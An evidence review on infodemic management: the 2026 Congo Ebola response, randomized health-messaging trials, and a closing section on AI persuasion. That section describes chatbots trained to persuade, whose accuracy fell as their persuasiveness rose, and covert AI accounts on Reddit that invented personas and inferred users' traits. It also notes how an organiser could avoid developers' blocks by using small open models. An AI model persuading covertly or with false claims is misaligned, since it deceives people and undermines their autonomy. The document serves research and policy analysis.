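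HIFA's *Access to reliable information strengthens the Ebola response* (2026) reproduces extracts from a story WHO published in late July from Kigonze, a settlement for displaced people near Bunia. "We have seen increased community acceptance," said Jack-Katson Katya Maliro, who leads WHO's work with communities in the country. He also said residents were reporting suspected cases sooner and referring more sick people to treatment centres. WHO's staff are well placed to notice such a change, but they were also running the programme. The extracts include no counts of alerts or referrals from before and after the programme began, and no comparison with a settlement it had not reached.

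The official figures show an outbreak that grew quickly around the time of that story and had not stopped growing by December.

| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases | Deaths | New cases per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 1,926 | 702 | – |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | about 590 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | about 490 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | about 440 |

The July figures come from WHO's *Communities help drive progress against Ebola* (2026), and the others from its regular bulletins, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The weekly averages are the totals divided by the number of weeks.

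Rising case numbers do not refute Maliro. If families stop hiding the sick, more patients get a test, and the count goes up even if the virus spreads no faster. The number of laboratories also grew, from two at the start to more than two dozen. Where people die is a better check on acceptance, because a family that trusts the treatment centre is more likely to take a patient there in time. WHO recorded 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November (63 percent) in communities rather than in treatment centres. Africa CDC's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by United Nations agencies and their partners, gives a similar share for all confirmed deaths, two-thirds. So there is little sign that more of the dying were reaching care, although distance and fighting, as well as fear, keep people away from treatment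 centres.

Other reports suggest that acceptance was uneven. Insecurity Insight's *Tracking Aid Narratives on Social Media* (2026) records that on 18 June residents attacked and destroyed an Ebola treatment centre in Bunia, the city beside Kigonze. WHO's *Reconciling Ebola response and community needs to prevent transmission* (2026) describes a family in Mutumbi, 25 kilometres outside Bunia, who held up a burial for more than 24 hours in September because they believed a body bag would condemn the dead person's soul. Their custom was to show their love by lying on the body, which is one of the most dangerous things a mourner can do after an Ebola death. In its bulletin on the figures for 2 December, WHO still listed community fear among the obstacles to tracing contacts. Health workers were following up 79 to 84 percent of contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent.

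The strongest evidence for the programme is where responders controlled the outbreak. By mid-November, according to the joint statement, they had brought most of its early centres under control, including Mongbwalu and Rwampara, where crowds had burned isolation and treatment tents in May. In Bunia, new cases had halved. About nine in ten registered deaths led to a safe burial, and responders had trained 46,000 community members and 17,000 community health workers. It is hard to see how they could have done this if hostility had stayed at its May level.

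But these are also the places where responders had been working longest, and where most of the beds and laboratories went first. Residents had seen neighbours die of Ebola, which may have persuaded them more than any radio programme. The towns where the outbreak came under control may also have been easier to reach. Transmission shifted to places where armed groups were fighting. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections* (2026) reports that in the three weeks to 7 November, cases fell in Ituri but rose by 31 percent in neighbouring North Kivu.

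WHO names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response, and listening to residents would not have stopped the rebel attacks. On 5 November armed men killed 66 people in Cantine-Aloya, a town in North Kivu, and burned three health facilities. Responders lost track of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with Ebola patients. Cullinan's *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (2026) reports that officials blamed the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamist rebel group. Later that month, allAfrica's *Heavy Fighting in Ituri Traps DR Congo Ebola Responders* (2026) reports, fighting near a hospital in Ituri forced Ebola workers to shelter in its maternity ward for more than 24 hours.

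WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care by 12 November. That total is a poor measure of public trust because it combines attacks by rebels with attacks by frightened or angry neighbours. A fair test of infodemic management would count only the attacks by neighbours, but the published totals do not separate the two.

The response also did not resolve one grievance that listening had identified early. In June, online commenters linked unpaid health workers to the rumour that officials were making money from Ebola. In November, the joint statement still listed late pay for frontline workers among the things that slowed the response and caused tension. Cullinan reports that Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with teams in the region, saw a "troubling disconnect" between the money given and what reached patients and staff. The persistence of the "Ebola business" rumour is weak evidence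 that answering rumours fails, because nobody had resolved the complaint behind it.

### Why credit is hard to assign

None of the three cases includes a comparison with places that went without the programme. Simply comparing health zones afterwards would not fill that gap, because agencies send more listeners to the zones with the most resistance, which would make listening look as though it caused hostility. A comparison over time has the opposite bias. Agencies spend most when an outbreak is at its worst, as they did in Congo in May 2019, and outbreaks tend to decline after their peak for many reasons, so whatever the agencies added last seems to have worked.

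Case counts, the outcome that matters most, also depend on trust. Families in a hostile district hide patients, which lowers the count, and the count rises when they start to cooperate. In 2026, screeners from the International Organization for Migration found 71 people with Ebola on informal routes that the authorities did not monitor, which gives an idea of how many infections the official system might miss. Deaths are harder to hide, but their number depends on treatment, distance and fighting as well as trust.

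Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. In November 2021 WHO convened 86 participants from 28 countries to discuss how to quantify the harm that infodemics do. Wilhelm, Ballalai and colleagues (2023) summarise the meeting in *Measuring the Burden of Infodemics*. The participants called for standard definitions, a review of existing data and a technical working group, all of which are preliminary steps. Wilhelm and colleagues say that nobody has robustly measured the cost of infodemics. They trace one estimate, that COVID-19 misinformation cost the United States between $50 million and $300 million a day, to a single academic brief. John and colleagues repeat this range as established fact.

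A ministry that cannot start a feedback programme everywhere at once could get better evidence by choosing the order of health zones by lottery, then comparing the zones that had started with those still waiting. It would need to count something residents do, such as bringing in a sick relative within two days, and record it the same way in both groups. Controlled trials have tested single messages this way, but a programme involves much more than a message, and in an emergency responders may think it wrong to make a high-risk zone wait. They could still vary how they respond, for example by sending a local pastor first in some villages and a medical team first in others.

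For now, small outcomes are easier to attribute to infodemic management than large ones. In Bunia, a family refused to let health workers take samples from a dead relative or manage the burial. Kahondwa reports that they agreed to both after several conversations with Ignace Bingi, a pastor they trusted. In Butembo, Ascuntar reports, an information centre heard a rumour in January 2020 that an Ebola vaccine harmed women's fertility, and 67 people accepted vaccination after a campaign to answer it. Cases like these show what people refused, who spoke to them and what they did next. Some of the 67 might have come forward anyway, and journalists and aid organisations seldom write about pastors who fail to persuade a family. Still, a refusal that turns into consent within days leaves much less room for other explanations than a national curve that falls over six months.

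### Rumours that nobody planned

Most of the talk in these outbreaks had no organiser. Ange Adihe Kasongo, who founded the Congolese fact-checking service Balobaki Check, told Nehring and Sittig that misinformation in rural areas starts in conversation and reaches social media later. Miners told Kasongo that a ghost coffin had brought Ebola, or that a mine manager had arranged it as a sacrifice to appease the earth. Fact-checkers only later found popular videos in French claiming that Congo's president had ordered the disease to be created.

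Some of the false claims may have been organised. Social Science in Humanitarian Action, a research group that briefed responders during the 2018–2020 outbreak, noted at the time that civil society leaders and journalists alleged local politicians were behind some of them. Nehring and Sittig also report that Russian online accounts accused foreign aid workers of spreading the virus. Neither source establishes how much these efforts added to what people were already saying.

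This limits what the outbreaks can teach about planned campaigns. The clear window in the body bag worked, as far as anyone can tell, because the people who feared theft wanted to know what had happened to their relatives, and now they could look. Someone paid to discredit the burial teams would not be seeking an answer. That person could claim the next day that the teams had removed the organs before closing the bag, or could switch to a story about the vaccine. Either move would also make the measurements less reliable. In the Red Cross data, a decline in talk of stolen organs counts as progress, but the same decline would appear if an organiser had only changed the subject.

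The Irish case is the closest to organised opposition, since the parents' group campaigned openly for years. But its members were sincere, and they kept to one story about their daughters that doctors could examine and answer. The health service also knew who they were, so it never had to work out whether large numbers of worried parents online were real.

The mechanism in the outbreaks might still help against a planned campaign. Nehring and Sittig argue that people who spread health falsehoods for political ends exploit existing distrust, so paying nurses and respecting burial customs should leave them less to exploit. This inference is reasonable, but none of the three cases tested it.

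## Which messages and messengers worked in controlled trials?

Controlled trials have the comparison group that the outbreaks lacked, because researchers randomly choose which people, clinics or counties get a message. What a trial can prove depends on what the researchers measured. Some recorded what people did, using phone locations, vaccination registers or case reports. Others asked people what they believed, though giving a favourable answer takes less effort than going to a clinic.

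### Requests that changed behaviour

In November 2020, as COVID-19 cases rose across the United States, six physicians filmed 20-second smartphone videos asking people to stay home for Thanksgiving. Nine physicians and nurses did the same before Christmas. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, ran the videos as Facebook advertisements in 13 states. They randomly chose half of 820 counties and targeted three-quarters of the zip codes in each of those, and one quarter in each of the others. This let them compare travel between counties, using Facebook's published location data, and infections between zip codes, using states' published case counts. The videos reached about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

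In the three days before each holiday, users in the heavily targeted counties cut the distance they travelled by about 1 percentage point more than users elsewhere. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change, so the videos seem to have discouraged long trips rather than local visits. In the two weeks that began five days after the holiday, zip codes that received the videos had 3.5 percent fewer new infections (95 percent confidence interval, 0.7 to 6.2 percent). This difference faded in later weeks.

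This is unusually good evidence because neither outcome relies on self-reports. But the effect per viewer was small, and users watched at least 15 seconds of the video less than 2 percent of the times it appeared. Before Christmas, the researchers dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties because they feared a backlash, but the Thanksgiving data showed no sign of one.

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) reports a trial in Zimbabwe that produced a much larger estimate from much weaker evidence. The trial was run with Kubatana, an online civil society group with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. In each of two weeks during a national lockdown, Kubatana sent a message to half of its mailing lists on Monday and to the other half on Saturday, and surveyed both halves on the Thursday in between. The first message explained how COVID-19 spreads and why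 people should keep their distance, and the second refuted a viral claim about fake cures. Subscribers who had already received the message got about 7 percentage points more of the factual questions right than those who had not, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary).

People may not admit to breaking a lockdown, so the researchers used a list experiment. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities and reported how many they had done in the past three days, without saying which. Others saw the same list with a fifth item, visiting friends or family outside the home. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who had visited. The estimate was 37 percent among those still waiting for the message and 7 percent among those who had received it.

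The full 30-point drop is hard to believe. The survey drew 864 replies from only 1 to 2 percent of subscribers, who had already chosen to hear from Kubatana. Behaviour also changed more than four times as much as knowledge did. The effect was about as large in the second week, when the message was about fake cures rather than visits. The messages probably did some good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the survey came only three days later. Subscribers may also tire of such messages, since half as many answered in the second week.

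The same three researchers and two others tested a longer programme in South Africa, reported in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues). It encouraged people to follow biweekly fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months. Participants absorbed much of the content and became better at discerning misinformation, which may or may not change how they act.

### Vaccination was harder to change

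The largest set of trials concerns COVID-19 vaccines. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 experiments that 174 health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. In each experiment, the platform chose at random which users could see the advertisements, then surveyed some users from each group. On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7 percent. The collection covers nearly every such experiment on the two platforms in that period, so the average includes the failures.

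A typical experiment drew 1,861 replies and could reliably detect only a change of about 6 points, more than ten times the average effect. By the loosest standard in common use, 99 of the 819 experiments found an effect, but about 82 would have done so by chance. A health agency that judges a campaign by its own small survey is therefore likely to be misled.

The advertisements most improved people's knowledge of how to get a vaccine, which rose by 1.23 points. They also improved beliefs about safety, importance and what other people thought of vaccination. Athey and colleagues found no significant average effect on willingness to be vaccinated or on whether people considered the advertiser a trustworthy source, so an agency that enters a crisis without credibility should not expect to gain it through advertisements.

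UNICEF came closest to testing the whole infodemic management routine in a trial. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* (Winters, Christie and colleagues, 2023) describes how UNICEF's teams analysed public Facebook posts and survey data in Ukraine, India and Pakistan to learn why people hesitated to get vaccinated. The teams then wrote advertisements for each country, tested them on random groups of users and kept the ones that performed best. In Ukraine, half of the 24 provinces started the campaign five weeks before the rest. In India, the researchers randomly assigned 40 of 174 districts to receive it for six weeks. Pakistan had no comparison group, because officials wanted to run the campaign in all 25 selected city districts.

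The advertisements reached more than 110 million people and drew 2.9 million clicks, but vaccination records showed no increase. The confidence intervals rule out a rise in weekly vaccinations of more than about 1 percent in Ukraine and 4 percent in India. The estimate for Pakistan is too imprecise to be useful. Meta, which owns Facebook, paid for the study and had no obvious reason to want this result.

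Timing may explain part of the failure. The Indian campaign began in February 2022, 13 months after vaccination started there, and the Ukrainian trial ended on the day Russia invaded. Many people who were easy to persuade had probably already been vaccinated. But the result shows that an advertisement can do well in tests of attitudes and then fail to get people vaccinated.

Real doctors and nurses did no better at that stage of the pandemic. Ho, Breza and colleagues, in *The Impact of Large-Scale Social Media Advertising Campaigns on COVID-19 Vaccination*, ran campaigns in the United States and France during the Omicron wave. Some messages addressed unvaccinated people, and others asked viewers to encourage unvaccinated people they knew. The data rule out increases in first doses above 0.16 percentage points in the United States and 0.021 in France. Several of the researchers had also run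 the holiday trial, where videos by health professionals did change behaviour.

Results from other countries fit the same pattern. *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination*, which covers two experiments in Nigeria, reports that people became less hesitant and more likely to see vaccination as normal. It also reports a rise in vaccinations that was not statistically significant. In Mexico, according to *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, three of the four campaigns that measured the perceived importance of vaccination raised it by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Worries about side effects did not change.

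Newer trials have tried to improve the message itself, with little success. *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Among Adults* describes a spring 2024 trial in which American adults who had skipped the latest COVID-19 vaccine were randomly given standard public health advice, a message using techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or a short inoculation message, a form of prebunking. The trial measured whether people got vaccinated. The therapy-based message made no significant difference, and the inoculation message showed some promise only in a subgroup of people still concerned about COVID-19. An earlier version of the paper concludes that existing messages may not be enough to change uptake substantially.

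A game that teaches players to recognise misleading claims about vaccines also had no detectable effect. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* compares people who played it with people who watched a video about climate change. The two groups did not differ in trust in vaccines or ability to spot misinformation, either straight afterwards or three weeks later. With 198 participants, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the gain in knowledge in Zimbabwe.

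### Neighbours as guarantors

Facebook users could not question the doctors in the videos or find out where they lived, but canvassers in Liberia were easier to find. In *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020) studied the government's door-to-door campaign in the capital, Monrovia, during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015. The campaign, which was not a randomized trial, faced a rumour much like "Ebola business" in Congo. In Monrovia, 38 percent of residents said that in July 2014 they had believed Ebola was a lie to get money for the government.

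The government first sent its own health ministry staff door to door. Residents met them with disbelief and violence, and some said the government was sending strangers to poison wells. Officials then recruited volunteers from the neighbourhoods, trained them for a day or two, gave them T-shirts or badges and assigned each to a few blocks. The volunteers tried to visit every home but missed many.

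Tsai and colleagues surveyed residents of 78 communities from December 2014. They compared the roughly 40 percent who remembered a visit in the previous five months with others in the same community who did not. Those who remembered a visit were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the health ministry, 26 points more likely to support burial by government workers, and 10 points less likely to say they had attended a banned public gathering. They were about as likely as the others to break the curfew. Visits from non-governmental organisations were associated with better knowledge of Ebola, but not strongly with compliance or trust in the government.

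The volunteers might have favoured receptive households, which would make them look more persuasive than they were. To check this, the researchers interviewed 610 people again in March 2015. Those who had trusted the government in December were no more likely to have received a visit since. Daily use of hand sanitiser rose 12 points more among people with a new visit than among the others. Trust in the ministry rose 10 points more, though that estimate is less certain, and belief that the ministry was corrupt did not change detectably. These results are all self-reported, but the second survey makes it harder to attribute them to which households the volunteers chose.

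Familiarity only partly explains why residents would believe a volunteer in a government T-shirt, since just 30 percent of those who remembered a visit already knew any of the canvassers. In some 80 interviews, people who had worked on the campaign said residents watched them for signs of sudden wealth. Accused of selling out his neighbours, one volunteer asked, "would I still be wearing slippers?" Others gave out their phone numbers or walked residents to the volunteers' own houses, so that people could find them if the information proved false. In MIT's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*, Tsai compared them to "guarantors for a loan."

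This explanation of the mechanism is plausible but less secure than the survey results. The interviewees were describing their own success, and the researchers deliberately chose more of them from communities with the most visits. Ebola was also killing more people by the time the volunteers replaced ministry staff, which would have made the disease harder to deny. If the explanation is right, though, the mechanism would be hard to copy in a campaign run by AI, because neighbours can't visit the home of an anonymous online account, even if a program can write what a canvasser would say.

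### Clinics that earned trust before Ebola

A trial in Sierra Leone shows more directly whether trust built in ordinary times lasts into a crisis. In *Building Resilient Health Systems*, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2020) set out to improve rural clinics and finished their final survey in June 2013, almost a year before the country's first Ebola case. They randomly assigned 254 government clinics to three groups. In the first, residents received scorecards on the clinic's services and met the staff to agree on improvements, with follow-up meetings for nine months. In the second, staff competed for a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. The third group carried on as before. Neither programme gave clinics extra medicines or equipment.

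Before Ebola arrived, patients in both programmes were more satisfied and used the clinics more. In the places with community meetings, deaths of children under five were 38 percent lower. The study then tracked the epidemic from September 2014 to April 2015 in 160 small districts, each with one clinic from the trial. Districts whose clinics had been in either programme reported 62 percent more Ebola cases, including suspected cases that turned out not to be Ebola. About one in seven reported patients died there, compared with one in four elsewhere, and the reduction in deaths came from the places with community meetings.

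The result supports the idea that reported cases can rise because people are cooperating, which matters for interpreting the figures from Congo in 2026. Christensen and colleagues considered whether the virus had simply spread more in the programme districts, but noted that negative tests rose too and found no significant change in the ratio of confirmed to total cases. The raw totals are less reassuring. In the programme districts, 248 of 1,530 reported cases were confirmed (16 percent), against 21 of 515 in the comparison districts (4 percent). A few chance clusters of infection could have produced part of this gap. Even without the confirmed cases, the programme districts reported about a third more cases per district, but a nearby cluster would also frighten more people into getting tested.

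It is also unclear how well the approach works elsewhere. An earlier trial of similar community meetings in Uganda found that child deaths fell by a third, but a later trial there found weak effects. Christensen and colleagues suggest that clinics in the later trial had less room to improve, because child mortality in Uganda had fallen by about half in the meantime.

### Effects and costs compared

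The figures below use different units and cannot be ranked directly. A point is a percentage point.

| Study | Design and sample | Main effect | What it measured | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, Liberia | Neighbours compared, not randomized; 1,188 residents | 10 points fewer at banned gatherings; 9 points more trusted the ministry | Reported behaviour, beliefs | Within 5 months of a visit |
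| Christensen and colleagues, Sierra Leone | Lottery among 254 clinics; 160 districts in the Ebola analysis | 62% more reported cases | Recorded behaviour | 1 to 2 years after the final survey |
| Bowles and colleagues, Zimbabwe | Lottery among mailing lists; 864 replies | 30 points fewer lockdown visits; 0.26 standard deviations more knowledge | Reported behaviour, knowledge | 3 days after the message |
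| Breza and colleagues, United States | Lottery among 820 counties and their zip codes | 1 point less travel; 3.5% fewer infections | Recorded behaviour, infections | Up to 3 weeks after the holiday |
| Athey and colleagues, worldwide | 819 randomized experiments; 1.5 million replies | 0.55 points more favourable answers, at $3.41 per person influenced | Beliefs | Persistence unknown |
| Winters and colleagues, Ukraine and India | Lottery among 24 provinces and 174 districts | No increase | Recorded vaccinations | During 5 to 10 weeks of advertising |
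| Ho and colleagues, United States and France | Two randomized trials | No increase above 0.16 points (US) or 0.021 points (France) | Recorded first doses | During the campaigns |

Athey and colleagues give the only figure for cost per person influenced. They estimate that $39.4 million of advertising changed the answers about 11.6 million people would give in a survey, at $3.41 per person. They also estimate a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, but their data don't include vaccinations. They calculated it by dividing $3.41 by 0.6, a figure from 2,710 American counties that links favourable survey answers to vaccination rates.

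This assumes that a person whose answer changes because of an advertisement is as likely to get vaccinated as one who already held that view. That is doubtful, because the advertisements did not detectably change willingness, the question closest to actual vaccination. The same calculation implies that advertisements raise vaccination by about 0.33 points, twice the largest effect consistent with Ho and colleagues' American data. Their trial came later, when fewer people were still undecided, so both findings may be right for their own time.

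Some other ways of raising vaccination look expensive beside $5.68. Athey and colleagues cite estimates of $49 and $68 per extra vaccination for a lottery in Ohio, and $88 to $380 for flu vaccines among older Americans. They also cite a YouTube experiment in randomly chosen American counties that cost about $1 per extra COVID-19 vaccination. The range is so wide that a health agency would do better to run its own trial than to budget from any one of these estimates.

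### What separated the successes

The successful messages mostly asked for something specific that people could do at once, such as cancelling a trip or staying away from a crowd. Similarly, Athey and colleagues report that in California, a text reminder sent one day after people learned they were eligible raised COVID-19 vaccination by 3.57 percentage points. But UNICEF's advertisements failed even though they linked to a page for booking a vaccination. The Californian reminder probably did better because it reached many people who already meant to get vaccinated. Specific requests seem to help people act on an intention they already have, and much less often create a new one.

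Contact before the crisis also seems to help. The best evidence is from Sierra Leone, where a lottery decided which clinics met their patients' representatives before the epidemic. Kubatana's subscribers had also chosen to hear from it before COVID-19. But prior contact is not essential for a small effect, since the holiday videos reduced travel a little even though the doctors in them were strangers to nearly everyone who watched. The three studies with larger effects on behaviour took place where people already knew the source or could hold someone to account, but two of them relied on self-reports.

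The evidence for accountable messengers is weaker than infodemic managers assume. None of these studies randomly varied the messenger while keeping the message the same. In Liberia the government replaced its staff with volunteers everywhere, and in the Facebook trials the comparison group saw no video. *Measuring community engagement and trust in community health workers* describes a larger trial in Haiti, Malawi and Rwanda that recruited community health workers, the kind of local messenger that responders rely on. The trial randomly assigns them to receive 12 months of text messages on different subjects and in different styles, so it also varies the message rather than the messenger. A direct test would give residents and ministry employees the same script and randomly assign them to streets.

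Like most of the outbreak rumours, the false claims in these trials had no known organiser who could adapt them to corrections. After Kubatana's Monday message about fake cures, someone running a campaign with AI could have promoted another fake cure by Tuesday, two days before the survey.

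## How far do AI persuasion campaigns move people?

Researchers have tested AI persuasion much as others tested health messages, in randomized trials. In most of the AI trials, paid participants discuss a political issue with a chatbot for a few minutes, and their opinions shift by several points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots look far stronger than the health advertisements on Facebook, which raised favourable answers by about half a point. But the chatbot participants had agreed to a conversation, and a campaign has to find people who will have one.

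### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest trials come from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 large language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses. The journal corrected the article in February 2026 because the original had counted responses as participants.

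In one study, UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI model instructed to argue for one side. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. Participants earned their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, about nine minutes. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

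Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. An organiser therefore doesn't need access to the best commercial models, whose developers may block such use. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the same method.

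Telling a model which strategy to use raised persuasion by up to 27 percent. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human canvassers use did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

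Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different final training. Final training probably had this effect because persuasion depended heavily on how many claims a model made in the conversation, which final training and instructions can change directly. Using personal data about the participant added 0.43 points.

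### Why the most persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81 percent as accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. A smaller share of claims was accurate where the AI was more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate dropped from 78 to 62 percent.

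The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, a large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of asking for so many claims, perhaps because a model runs short of true ones that favour its side.

The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the best model, instructions, training and personal data. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. If a fact-checker refuted all the inaccurate claims, about 15 would remain, and these could still be one-sided. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters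 in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

These experiments used models from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on 19,145 participants. In its August trial, conversations raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a real campaign advertisement. The same three researchers and their colleagues had found no such advantage with older models. The 2026 study could not reproduce the general gain from instructing models to use facts. Those instructions helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. The 27 percent figure from the UK trials may therefore not hold for other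 models.

### Conversations before three elections

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about tuition fees. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned participants to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans each talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Likely Trump voters who talked to one supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead attributes the shift of almost four points to Harris voters and gives 2.3 points for Trump voters, but the shift was modest in either case.

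The shifts were bigger elsewhere. *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* (Particle News) reports changes of around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-digit shifts in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason is that most Americans in 2024 already knew Donald Trump well, while many Massachusetts voters had probably thought little about psychedelics.

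About a third of the effect remained after a month. Science News reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who has run similar experiments, says in the article that the chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have put them on guard, but it also meant that everyone in the sample had agreed to listen.

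People can change their opinions without changing what they do, as the vaccine advertisements showed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI conversations also had sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions. But signing takes a few clicks, and nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can get people to travel to a clinic.

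### Why studies of personalization disagree

The UK experiments contradict earlier studies in which personalization helped a great deal. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. In the first, which comprised four experiments with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT tailored to the reader's preferences worked significantly better than general ones on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. In the second, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2 percent higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information.

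That percentage compares GPT-4 when it has personal data with a human who has none, so it includes both the effect of personalization and any general advantage GPT-4 has over people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that GPT-4's advantage shrank without the personal data, so some of it came from personalization.

Differences in units do not explain the gap. Dalmiere and colleagues convert the 81.2 percent into an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The UK gain of 0.43 points would be equally large only if most people's ratings were within a point or two of each other on a 100-point scale, which is very unlikely on divisive political issues.

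The format explains more of the difference in how much personal data helped. The ChatGPT messages were fixed texts, which cannot respond to what the reader thinks. In a conversation, people state their objections and even a chatbot without personal data can answer them, so a profile adds less. The GPT-4 debates were also conversations, but the sample was small. Small studies are more likely to overstate an effect by chance, and journals are more likely to publish the ones that do.

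Personal data helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing messages, the most elaborate of which trained the reward model on each participant's age, politics and stated reasons. None added more than one point, which suggests that the same arguments tend to work on most people. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts written for their own profiles, and GPT-4's personalized texts moved them no further than a neutral text. Training a small model on persuasive arguments did increase its effect, by 0.30 standard deviations.

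The UK estimate is the most reliable for one political conversation with a stranger, because its sample was by far the largest and its comparison isolated the effect of using personal data. It doesn't cover a chatbot that has collected information about someone for a year, or health decisions, where a pregnant woman and a miner may need different facts.

### Covert comments on Reddit

Unlike participants in these trials, users of r/ChangeMyView did not know they were in a study. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release.

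For some of the comments, a language model read the user's past posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The software then produced 16 candidate replies to each post, had another model choose one, and posted it after a random delay. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments adopted an identity, such as a trauma counsellor or an immigrant, and about 65 percent appealed to invented personal experience.

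The accounts won a publicly reported 6 to 12 deltas each, so undisclosed AI comments can persuade people who weren't recruited for a study. It is harder to say how much better or worse they did than human commenters. After moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, users were outraged, Reddit banned the accounts and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong". The researchers' draft paper was withdrawn. The released comments are not labelled by method, so they cannot show whether guessing people's politics helped.

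The setting also favoured persuasion. People go to r/ChangeMyView to hear the other side, and they read long replies to their own posts. Someone selling a false cure in a neighbourhood WhatsApp group would find fewer people who want their views challenged. But the experiment did show that software can invent a persona that people trust.

### Operations before the 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online, falsely accusing Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. Independent researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar accusation against Minnesota's governor,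 Tim Walz, in the previous election. By the next morning, several widely used chatbots were repeating the claim about Talarico.

This is good evidence of reach, but not of persuasion. A view count includes people outside Texas, people who scrolled past and people who shared the video to mock it. It also measures one video that many people saw, which is an older kind of propaganda than thousands of private conversations.

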